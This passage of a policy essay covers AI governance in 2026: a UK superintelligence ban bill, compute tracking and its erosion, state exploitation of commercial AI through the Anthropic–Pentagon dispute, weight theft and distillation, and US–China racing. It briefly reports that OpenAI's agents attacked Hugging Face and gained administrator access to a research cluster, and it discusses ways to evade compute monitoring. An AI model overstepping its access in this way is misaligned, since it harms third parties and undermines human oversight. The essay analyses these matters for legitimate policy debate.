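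Individuals could face life imprisonment for either offence. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $2 billion, plus up to about $2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The prohibitions would also bind the British government, whereas the catastrophe definitions in California and New York exclude lawful federal activity.

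Bloomington, Indiana, tried a ban without any such tests. Its city council voted 7–0 in November to prohibit AI capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), the law professor Fred Cate compares this to banning drugs that are "too strong" without saying how strong that is. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, accepted that the city couldn't yet enforce it but hoped hundreds of cities would pass similar laws and force national politicians to act. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced a veto on November 19. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she doubted the city's authority and worried that enforcement might require monitoring private digital activity.

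### What happened to the British bill

Sobel introduced his bill on September 8, telling Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes the government as open to narrower measures against national-security risks.

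MPs were due to debate the bill's principles for the first time at its second reading on Friday, November 13. It is unclear whether they did so that day. Bills from individual MPs compete for a few hours of Friday debate, and a single objection can block a bill that runs out of time. Mondaq had already said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his proposed response: four international guardrails on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. They don't include a cap or a ban.

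### How officials would police computing

A government that wanted to enforce a limit on training would look for large data centres, which are harder to hide than code. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, whereas a few chips can run the finished model. Stopping dangerous training is therefore much easier than stopping people from using a dangerous model.

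The first step is a register of who uses AI computing. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers. A designated data centre that rented 5,000 chips to a start-up would have to record the customer's identity, the amount of computing and, as far as it knew, the purpose. It would send regular returns to the government and report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Customers could lie about their purpose, so the government would also need other ways to find out what the chips were being used for.

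Tracking chips would help officials find clusters missing from the register. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so officials could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and compare the total with what registered data centres report. Barnett also proposes building location trackers into new chips and making the chips work only when their location is verified. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, which may leave no official records. Export controls can limit smuggling but cannot locate chips that have already been smuggled.

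Officials would then have to check what registered chips are doing. Inspectors could visit data centres and use tamper-proof cameras to check that nobody alters the equipment. Ideally, monitoring devices would distinguish prohibited training from ordinary use without revealing customers' data, but most are still prototypes and might not withstand an attack by a foreign government. If monitoring failed, the fallback would be to switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm that they were off. This would also stop hospitals and businesses from using existing models.

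The British draft would let inspectors test an AI system and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the results. This power is particularly useful because it would make it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the same test.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If training a model capable of causing a catastrophe would take 10^27 operations today, a law banning training runs above 10^26 would start with a tenfold safety margin.

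| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain | Operations needed, sixtyfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

With a threefold gain a year, the margin disappears after just over two years, and a company could then legally train the dangerous model. With a sixtyfold gain, this would take less than seven months. Even at the slower rate, the government would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year to keep the original margin. After three years the limit would be 3.7 × 10^24, lower than the European threshold that might soon cover hundreds of models. By then, a ban meant for dangerous projects would also stop many harmless ones.

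Eventually the necessary cluster could become too small to find. Inspectors can easily find a building with 100,000 chips, but 100 chips fit in an ordinary server room. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100 of them would complete about 1.3 × 10^24 in a year. At a threefold yearly gain, they could train the dangerous model within about a year if they started six years from now. At the sixtyfold rate, they could do so starting about 20 months from now.

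Developers could also split one training run across many small clusters, or get more ability from a smaller model by letting it work longer on each answer. Barnett concludes that a lasting limit on computing would also require limits on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Officials might have to track leading researchers and interview them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and it would do little good once AI systems could do the research themselves.

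### The closing-window argument

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt. His paper argues more narrowly that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI, even if they don't want to use it yet. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups. They could lose track of the hardware, limits on computing could stop working, a company could build a dangerous model, or restraint could become politically impossible because of lobbying, public dependence on AI or conflict between the United States and China.

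Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting such a model wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary training creates many copies and a government could not prove to a rival that none remained.

He recommends that governments track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring devices, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and share information with rival states. He thinks they should start now because there may be no clear warning before a point of no return. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it.

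Preparing early to restrain AI could be worth paying for even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that governments will one day need to restrain AI, and that early preparation would prevent catastrophe in one out of five such cases. Preparation then has a 1% chance of preventing catastrophe, so spending $10 billion on it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $1 trillion, as a pandemic can.

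The same reasoning does not automatically justify a moratorium, which would have far greater downsides. Barnett describes the downsides of preparation as relatively small but doesn't estimate them, and they may not all be small. For example, he would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would make universities and start-ups depend more on a few large cloud companies. The lack of a clear warning is also not a sufficient reason on its own, because it would have justified the same measures at any time in the past.

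The bigger weakness is that none of his five recommendations slows algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. In the example above, the computing requirement would keep falling even if governments had a perfect record of every chip. Tracking chips would give governments more time to decide, but they could not keep the option open indefinitely without restricting research. Reporting and chip tracking are still reasonable first steps because they would also help governments enforce export controls and investigate incidents.

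### The case against slowing down

Delay would cause harm. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some patients would die waiting for treatments that faster AI development could have produced. Workers and companies would also lose income. Supporters of limits reply that people could keep using existing models, and that Barnett's plan would allow some training for narrow, safe purposes such as some medical research. New drugs also have to go through clinical trials and manufacturing, which AI can speed up less than drug discovery. These replies are strong for a 90-day delay but weaker for a permanent ban, which could prevent some discoveries altogether.

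Another objection is that rivals would catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that the United States could "lose the race to China". The risk depends on the measure. Disclosure to the government would not slow anyone down. A 90-day wait is riskier, because the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in July. One wait could use up two fifths to three quarters of that lead, and repeated waits could eliminate it. Barnett accepts that lasting restraint requires verification between countries, so a strict national ban makes sense mainly as a step towards an agreement.

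Limits could also put too much power in a few hands. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Concentrating chips in a few data centres would strengthen the companies that own them, and monitoring researchers could become a way of controlling science. But an intelligence explosion without limits could concentrate power even more, because the first company or state to achieve one might be able to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Published criteria, expiry dates and review by courts would reduce the danger of abuse. The British draft has only some of these protections. Its emergency directions last up to six months, but ministers could renew them repeatedly by giving Parliament their reasons.

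Finally, many people doubt that the danger is near. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world a "hoax" and described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters. The companies' warnings deserve some suspicion, because strict rules can be easier on large developers than on new competitors. But governments also have more independent advice. Britain's AI Security Institute said in late November that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

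That uncertainty is a reason to match the strictness of the rules to the strength of the evidence. Governments could require disclosure now and write a law now that imposes a waiting period once automated research passes a published threshold. The threshold would have to be low enough to leave time to act, because Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking.

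## Can states exploit AI development that is driven by profit?

Governments that regulate AI companies also buy from them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, the department declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute fits a broader worry that companies seeking revenue are building tools that states will use for their own purposes.

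### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

1. Companies competing for revenue build powerful general-purpose abilities, and they spend less on safety and security than the public would want.
2. States want those abilities for war, espionage or power over their own citizens.
3. States can get them by buying them, putting pressure on the companies or stealing them.

If all three claims are true, profit-driven development supplies states with powerful and poorly protected AI. But states could also build such systems themselves, so the argument counts against commercial development only if companies would build them sooner than government laboratories would, or protect them less well.

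"Exploit" can also cover legitimate uses, such as a democracy buying software to defend its networks. The worry is about hostile states, and about uses that citizens would reject or that courts cannot check.

### Why a company may spend too little on safety

Suppose a company worth $50 billion is developing a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safety programme costing $1 billion would halve that chance. For society, the programme is well worth the cost because it would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion).

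The company, however, can lose only the $50 billion it is worth, no matter how large the damage, because bankruptcy wipes out the remaining claims. The programme therefore saves it an expected 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, which is a quarter of the programme's cost. A company that cared only about profit would skip the programme, even if the courts held it responsible for all the damage.

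The gap is smaller for richer companies. A company worth more than $200 billion would pay for the same programme if it expected to be held fully liable. But no company is rich enough to cover the damage from a disaster on the scale of a severe pandemic.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that investors expect rising revenue and push for market share, which can lead a company to sacrifice safety. He gives the example of AI systems that cannot act autonomously, which are safer but have far fewer commercial uses.

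Security against theft has the same problem. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the company loses some sales, while the people the service later attacks suffer the rest of the harm.

Companies have good commercial reasons to fix everyday faults, because customers leave a product that gives wrong answers or leaks their data. They have less commercial reason to prevent rare disasters, or harm to people who aren't their customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

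### Buying AI for the military

The best evidence on how a government gets AI from a company in its own country comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that both sides mostly did not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the department has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

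The terms for military users were already looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the department asks the model, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. If officials broke the terms, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak. A contract therefore offers little protection against a government that doesn't intend to honor it.

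### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include a similar clause.

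The department has a serious argument that a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation, because elected officials answer to voters for military decisions and a software supplier does not. Officials also feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation and that people would die as a result. The court agreed that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

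Hegseth threatened to do more than choose another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to government orders. The two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security. The government never used the Act against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it can force a company to change its terms or retrain a model.

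Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban in court, which let contractors still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

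The contract's small size helps explain why officials chose a wider penalty. For a company that takes in $20 billion, an agreement worth $100 million a year is only 0.5% of revenue, and scaring off other customers costs far more. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

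### Why two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A California court ruled for the company on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on September 25.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
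| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

The California judge found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access models already in military use. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation,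 the official who had written the memorandum told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit read the broader statute in the government's favour. The statute covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The dissenting judge thought the statute requires malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

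According to the law firm Steptoe, the majority based its view partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California ruling makes both look weaker. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

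The majority's reading applies to every developer, not only Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. A company that wants government work now has a financial reason to train fewer refusals into its models, which is the kind of influence the profit argument predicts.

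Neither ruling has ended the case. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote. Until the court acts, the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts.

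### Why one company's refusal may not matter

Anthropic's refusal is evidence against the claim that a government can make any profit-seeking company do what it wants. The company had other customers and could afford to lose the government's business. It could also sue, which may not be realistic in every country. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese company could hardly expect a court to exempt it.

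The refusal did less to keep AI from the military. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI's deal reportedly included safeguards. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a competitor, so his opinion doesn't settle how strong they were.

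Competition between companies gives a government more leverage than threats do. If five companies can supply a capability and four refuse, the government can still buy it from the fifth. A company's own red lines can delay or embarrass a government, but only a law binds every supplier and the government itself.

The government remained interested in Anthropic after the ban. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA started using its Mythos model in April. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that officials can also stop a company from selling to others, which gives them another kind of leverage.

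### Stealing weights and copying answers

A hostile government can seldom buy a restricted model openly, but it can try to steal its weights. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to do this, from bribing employees to planting malicious code, and judged that companies could not yet reliably stop the most capable states. The July incident at OpenAI supports that judgment, because if the company's own agents could gain administrator access to a research cluster, skilled spies with months to prepare might do the same.

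Actual cases of exploitation are harder to find than vulnerabilities. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with companies in China. The case shows that insiders can take valuable AI secrets, but it isn't evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

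A copier can distill a model without a break-in by collecting its answers through ordinary customer accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

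Copying a model is more expensive than that figure suggests, because the developer copying it still needs a capable model to train and the computers to train it. Distillation also transfers only the abilities that appear in the copied model's answers. Anthropic's allegation concerns companies, so it doesn't establish that the Chinese government directed them or received the results. Anthropic also supports strict limits on China's access to chips, which gives it a reason to stress the threat.

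The link to profit is clearer here than with theft. A company earns more by selling access to more customers, and each new account is another that a state could use to copy the model. Stricter identity checks and limits on unusual bulk use would help, but they would turn away some honest customers.

A foreign military needs neither method to use open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. As with Claude Gov, the company had no way to enforce its terms.

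### Selling chips to a rival

Chip sales are the best-documented example of commercial interests conflicting with security policy. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the United States would receive 25% of the revenue, so the government also had a financial interest in the sales.

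*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records that a House committee chairman released on November 19. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is almost nine times the upper estimate of 100,000 chips for training one frontier model, though the comparison is rough because chips differ in power. Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 of the chips and Alibaba half that number. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

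No approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The records therefore show what officials were willing to permit, but not what the Chinese military obtained.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China without approval. In October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

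According to the same newspaper, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over the case. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On November 23 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't prove the allegations of smuggling or espionage.

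A Chinese developer could also avoid importing chips by renting them in another country. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule about this loophole on November 16. Members of Congress want to go further in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the bill, but Congress had not settled the text by December 1.

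Nvidia has promised to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. It announced this while its chief executive was preparing to testify before Congress, which suggests that political pressure can also push a profit-seeking company towards better security.

### Using the profit motive for safety

Companies driven by profit are easier to steer than fanatics or secret military programmes because they respond to money. A government can make careless conduct more expensive or allow only careful companies to sell their products.

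Liability is the most direct method. If victims can sue a developer for harm its model causes, the developer has a reason to take precautions. Victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which can be difficult when a criminal or another company's software was also involved. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but it wouldn't change the example above, because the company still couldn't pay more than the $50 billion it is worth.

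Compulsory insurance could fill part of that gap. Suppose the law made the company carry $150 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the insurer set the premium according to the risk. Halving the chance of catastrophe would then cut the company's premiums by $750 million and its own expected losses by $250 million. These savings together equal the cost of the safety programme, so the company would break even. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's precautions, because it would have to pay if they failed.

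Finding that much cover would be very hard. Insurers use past losses to price risks, and there have been no AI catastrophes. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where US law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a major accident. These arrangements cover about $16 billion in total, roughly a tenth of what the example needs, and the law limits the operators' liability beyond that.

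The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay for near misses, while they still have the money. In the example, the damage would exceed the company's worth by $950 billion. If courts expected about 100 serious near misses for every catastrophe, they could divide that sum among them, adding $9.5 billion in punitive damages to each. Nobody knows the true ratio, however, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so legislators would probably have to create a separate penalty.

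Governments can also steer companies through purchasing. The US government already requires federally funded laboratories to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and it could buy AI only from developers that pass independent security tests. With his clause, Hegseth instead used purchasing power to remove restrictions.

States can use access to a large market in much the same way. The European Union can impose safety duties on American developers because they want European customers. China uses access to its market mainly to make companies suppress forbidden content. These methods make companies more responsive to whatever the state wants, so whether they improve safety depends on who sets the conditions and who can challenge them.

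### A network of non-profit laboratories

Bengio proposes moving some of the most sensitive work from companies to a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Their sole mission would be to build safe AI that can defend humanity against AI systems that have escaped control. Governments would provide most of the money, and an umbrella organisation would set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep many of them from the public, so that attackers could not study the defences. They would pass on safe by-products, such as medical advances, to universities and companies.

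He wants several laboratories because any one could fail. If one of them lost control of a system, the others could oppose it with AI of similar ability. If one country stopped being a democracy, it would not hold the only advanced system.

Bengio also warns that governments could use the work of publicly funded laboratories to gain military or economic dominance over other countries, or political dominance over opponents at home. He proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together, with rules that forbid these uses. A country that provided a fifth of a laboratory's budget would have less power over it than one that provided all of it. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three catastrophic risks from AI, alongside destruction by weak actors and loss of control.

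The governments that would enforce the plan's rules are the ones most tempted to break them, and secrecy would make violations harder to notice. Each additional laboratory with the strongest models would also give thieves another target.

Money is an even bigger obstacle. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later because it needed more capital. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million, far less than a leading company spends on computing. A public network could do useful safety research on a modest budget, but it would need sustained funding on the scale of a major defence programme to match commercial models.

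### Should companies lead?

In a 2018 talk, the researcher Jade Leung argued that companies should lead early AI governance. She said that governments write rules slowly, lack technical knowledge, and have authority only within their borders, while companies see new AI abilities first and already operate worldwide. In her view, even selfish companies would have reasons to act well, because they want to avoid clumsy regulation, keep customers and employees, and do business in a stable world.

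Her example was DNA synthesis, where suppliers screened orders voluntarily before the US government adopted a policy. Voluntary screening still has gaps, because a company that shows a precaution works cannot make its rivals adopt it.

Leung accepted that companies could not do the job alone, because they cannot pass laws and outsiders are better placed to check compliance. Her point about expertise has also weakened. Britain's AI Security Institute now tests frontier models with its own specialists, and Leung became its chief technology officer.

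### Are governments the greater danger?

Other critics think handing control to governments would make matters worse. Politicians face elections every few years, while most victims of a global catastrophe would live abroad or in the future. Governments also compete for military advantage and can use AI for policing and propaganda. The critics cite nuclear technology, where states strictly regulated civilian power but still built enough weapons to destroy cities many times over. On this view, regulation would slow useful applications of AI without restricting the most dangerous ones.

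American law gives this objection some support. California and New York laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophe, so a military project could avoid duties that apply to a company doing similar work.

But regulating companies and building military AI are separate decisions, and a government that leaves companies alone can still spend heavily on autonomous weapons. If military AI depends on commercial research, as the Pentagon's reliance on outside suppliers suggests, then rules that slow risky commercial development would also slow some military uses. The objection is a good reason to extend safety rules to public agencies, but not to leave companies unregulated.

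### Which versions of the argument hold

States can exploit profit-driven AI development in a modest sense, since they buy the general-purpose abilities that companies build for profit. The worked example also gives good reason to expect too little spending on security and on preventing rare disasters, though the size of the shortfall is unknown.

The US government cannot always force a domestic company to cooperate. Anthropic refused and won one of its two cases. Governments are more likely to be able to force any company at home where courts are not independent. But a government, including the US government, rarely needs to force a company when several are competing to supply it.

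On present evidence, foreign states could more plausibly exploit commercial AI development by buying chips or distilling models than by stealing weights, though the most serious accusations remain unproven. Export controls and better laboratory security are worthwhile even without proof, because a government cannot take back chips or weights once a rival has them.

Profit alone does not explain why states can exploit AI development. A publicly funded laboratory would produce the same abilities, and the state, as its main funder, could claim them even more easily. Removing profit would reduce the pressure to launch early, but it would not reduce any state's demand for surveillance or weapons. Legislatures would have to limit surveillance and weapons uses directly, in rules that apply to the government whether it buys a model, builds one or downloads it.

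## Can rival states agree on limits?

A government that slows its own AI companies risks letting a rival overtake them. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what it may develop.

### Why rivals race even when neither wants to

Suppose two states each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and restraining their developers. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. A state that races while the other holds back gains a military and economic lead. The last column also accounts for the chance of a disaster, such as loss of control, that would lower both states' scores by 10 points no matter who caused it. The chance is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do.

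| What the states do | Scores if racing is safe | Scores if racing can cause a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

If racing is safe, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

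A shared disaster changes the incentives. Racing against a restrained rival now scores 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races (0 instead of −0.5). Each state therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If neither can see what the other is doing, a little suspicion on one side can start a race that both would regret. Both could safely begin with restraint if each could watch the other and change course in time.

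Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one government thinks racing alone carries a risk below 10%, it will still prefer to race, and its rival will then race too, even if the rival takes the danger seriously. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax.

Cooperation is easier when states choose repeatedly, even if racing is safe. Suppose they choose every year, and both race permanently once one catches the other cheating. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheating state gains one point a year until it is caught and loses one point a year afterwards. It ends up worse off if the agreement would have lasted longer after detection than detection took, so slowing detection from one year to five raises the time needed from more than one further year to more than five.

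This reasoning fails if a short lead decides everything. Trump told reporters in November that "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its name for AI in general (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). A leader who believes this does not expect later rounds to matter.

The two states aren't equally advanced in AI either. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September Trump put the American lead at a year or more and suggested that China wanted to stop US progress for that reason. The gap may be smaller. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, though this is only a rough guide to China's position because some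 Chinese models are closed. Still, a state that expects to win has more reason to race than the table suggests, and one that is behind may suspect that any limit would keep it there.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's release, summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two items and adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

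Neither the US nor China has publicly defined what counts as an AI incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the US had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. An attack by one company's AI agents on another company, like the one on Hugging Face in July, might not count as a threat to national security. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

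Public accounts do not make clear whether the November round took place. The Korea Times interpreted the American wording as referring to the two presidents' meeting that month. The Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a separate session on AI.

### The November understanding on military decisions

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it did not mention military decisions.

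The leaders did put another military matter in writing that day, reaffirming in a joint declaration with President Vladimir Putin of Russia that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). There is also a precedent for a written statement on AI. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published accounts of the affirmation.

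The new understanding has no text, so its scope is unclear. Bessent described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds. He later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, which would leave out most individual drone strikes. He also did not explain what counts as involvement, which could mean that a commander approves every target or that a commander launches a thousand drones and lets them choose their targets.

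Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials could develop those scenarios together without revealing how their weapons work.

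The understanding has had no visible effect on military plans. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and Frudd mentions no change to the command since Shenzhen.

### What neither side has conceded

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
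| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions | A human must be involved, according to Bessent | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report |
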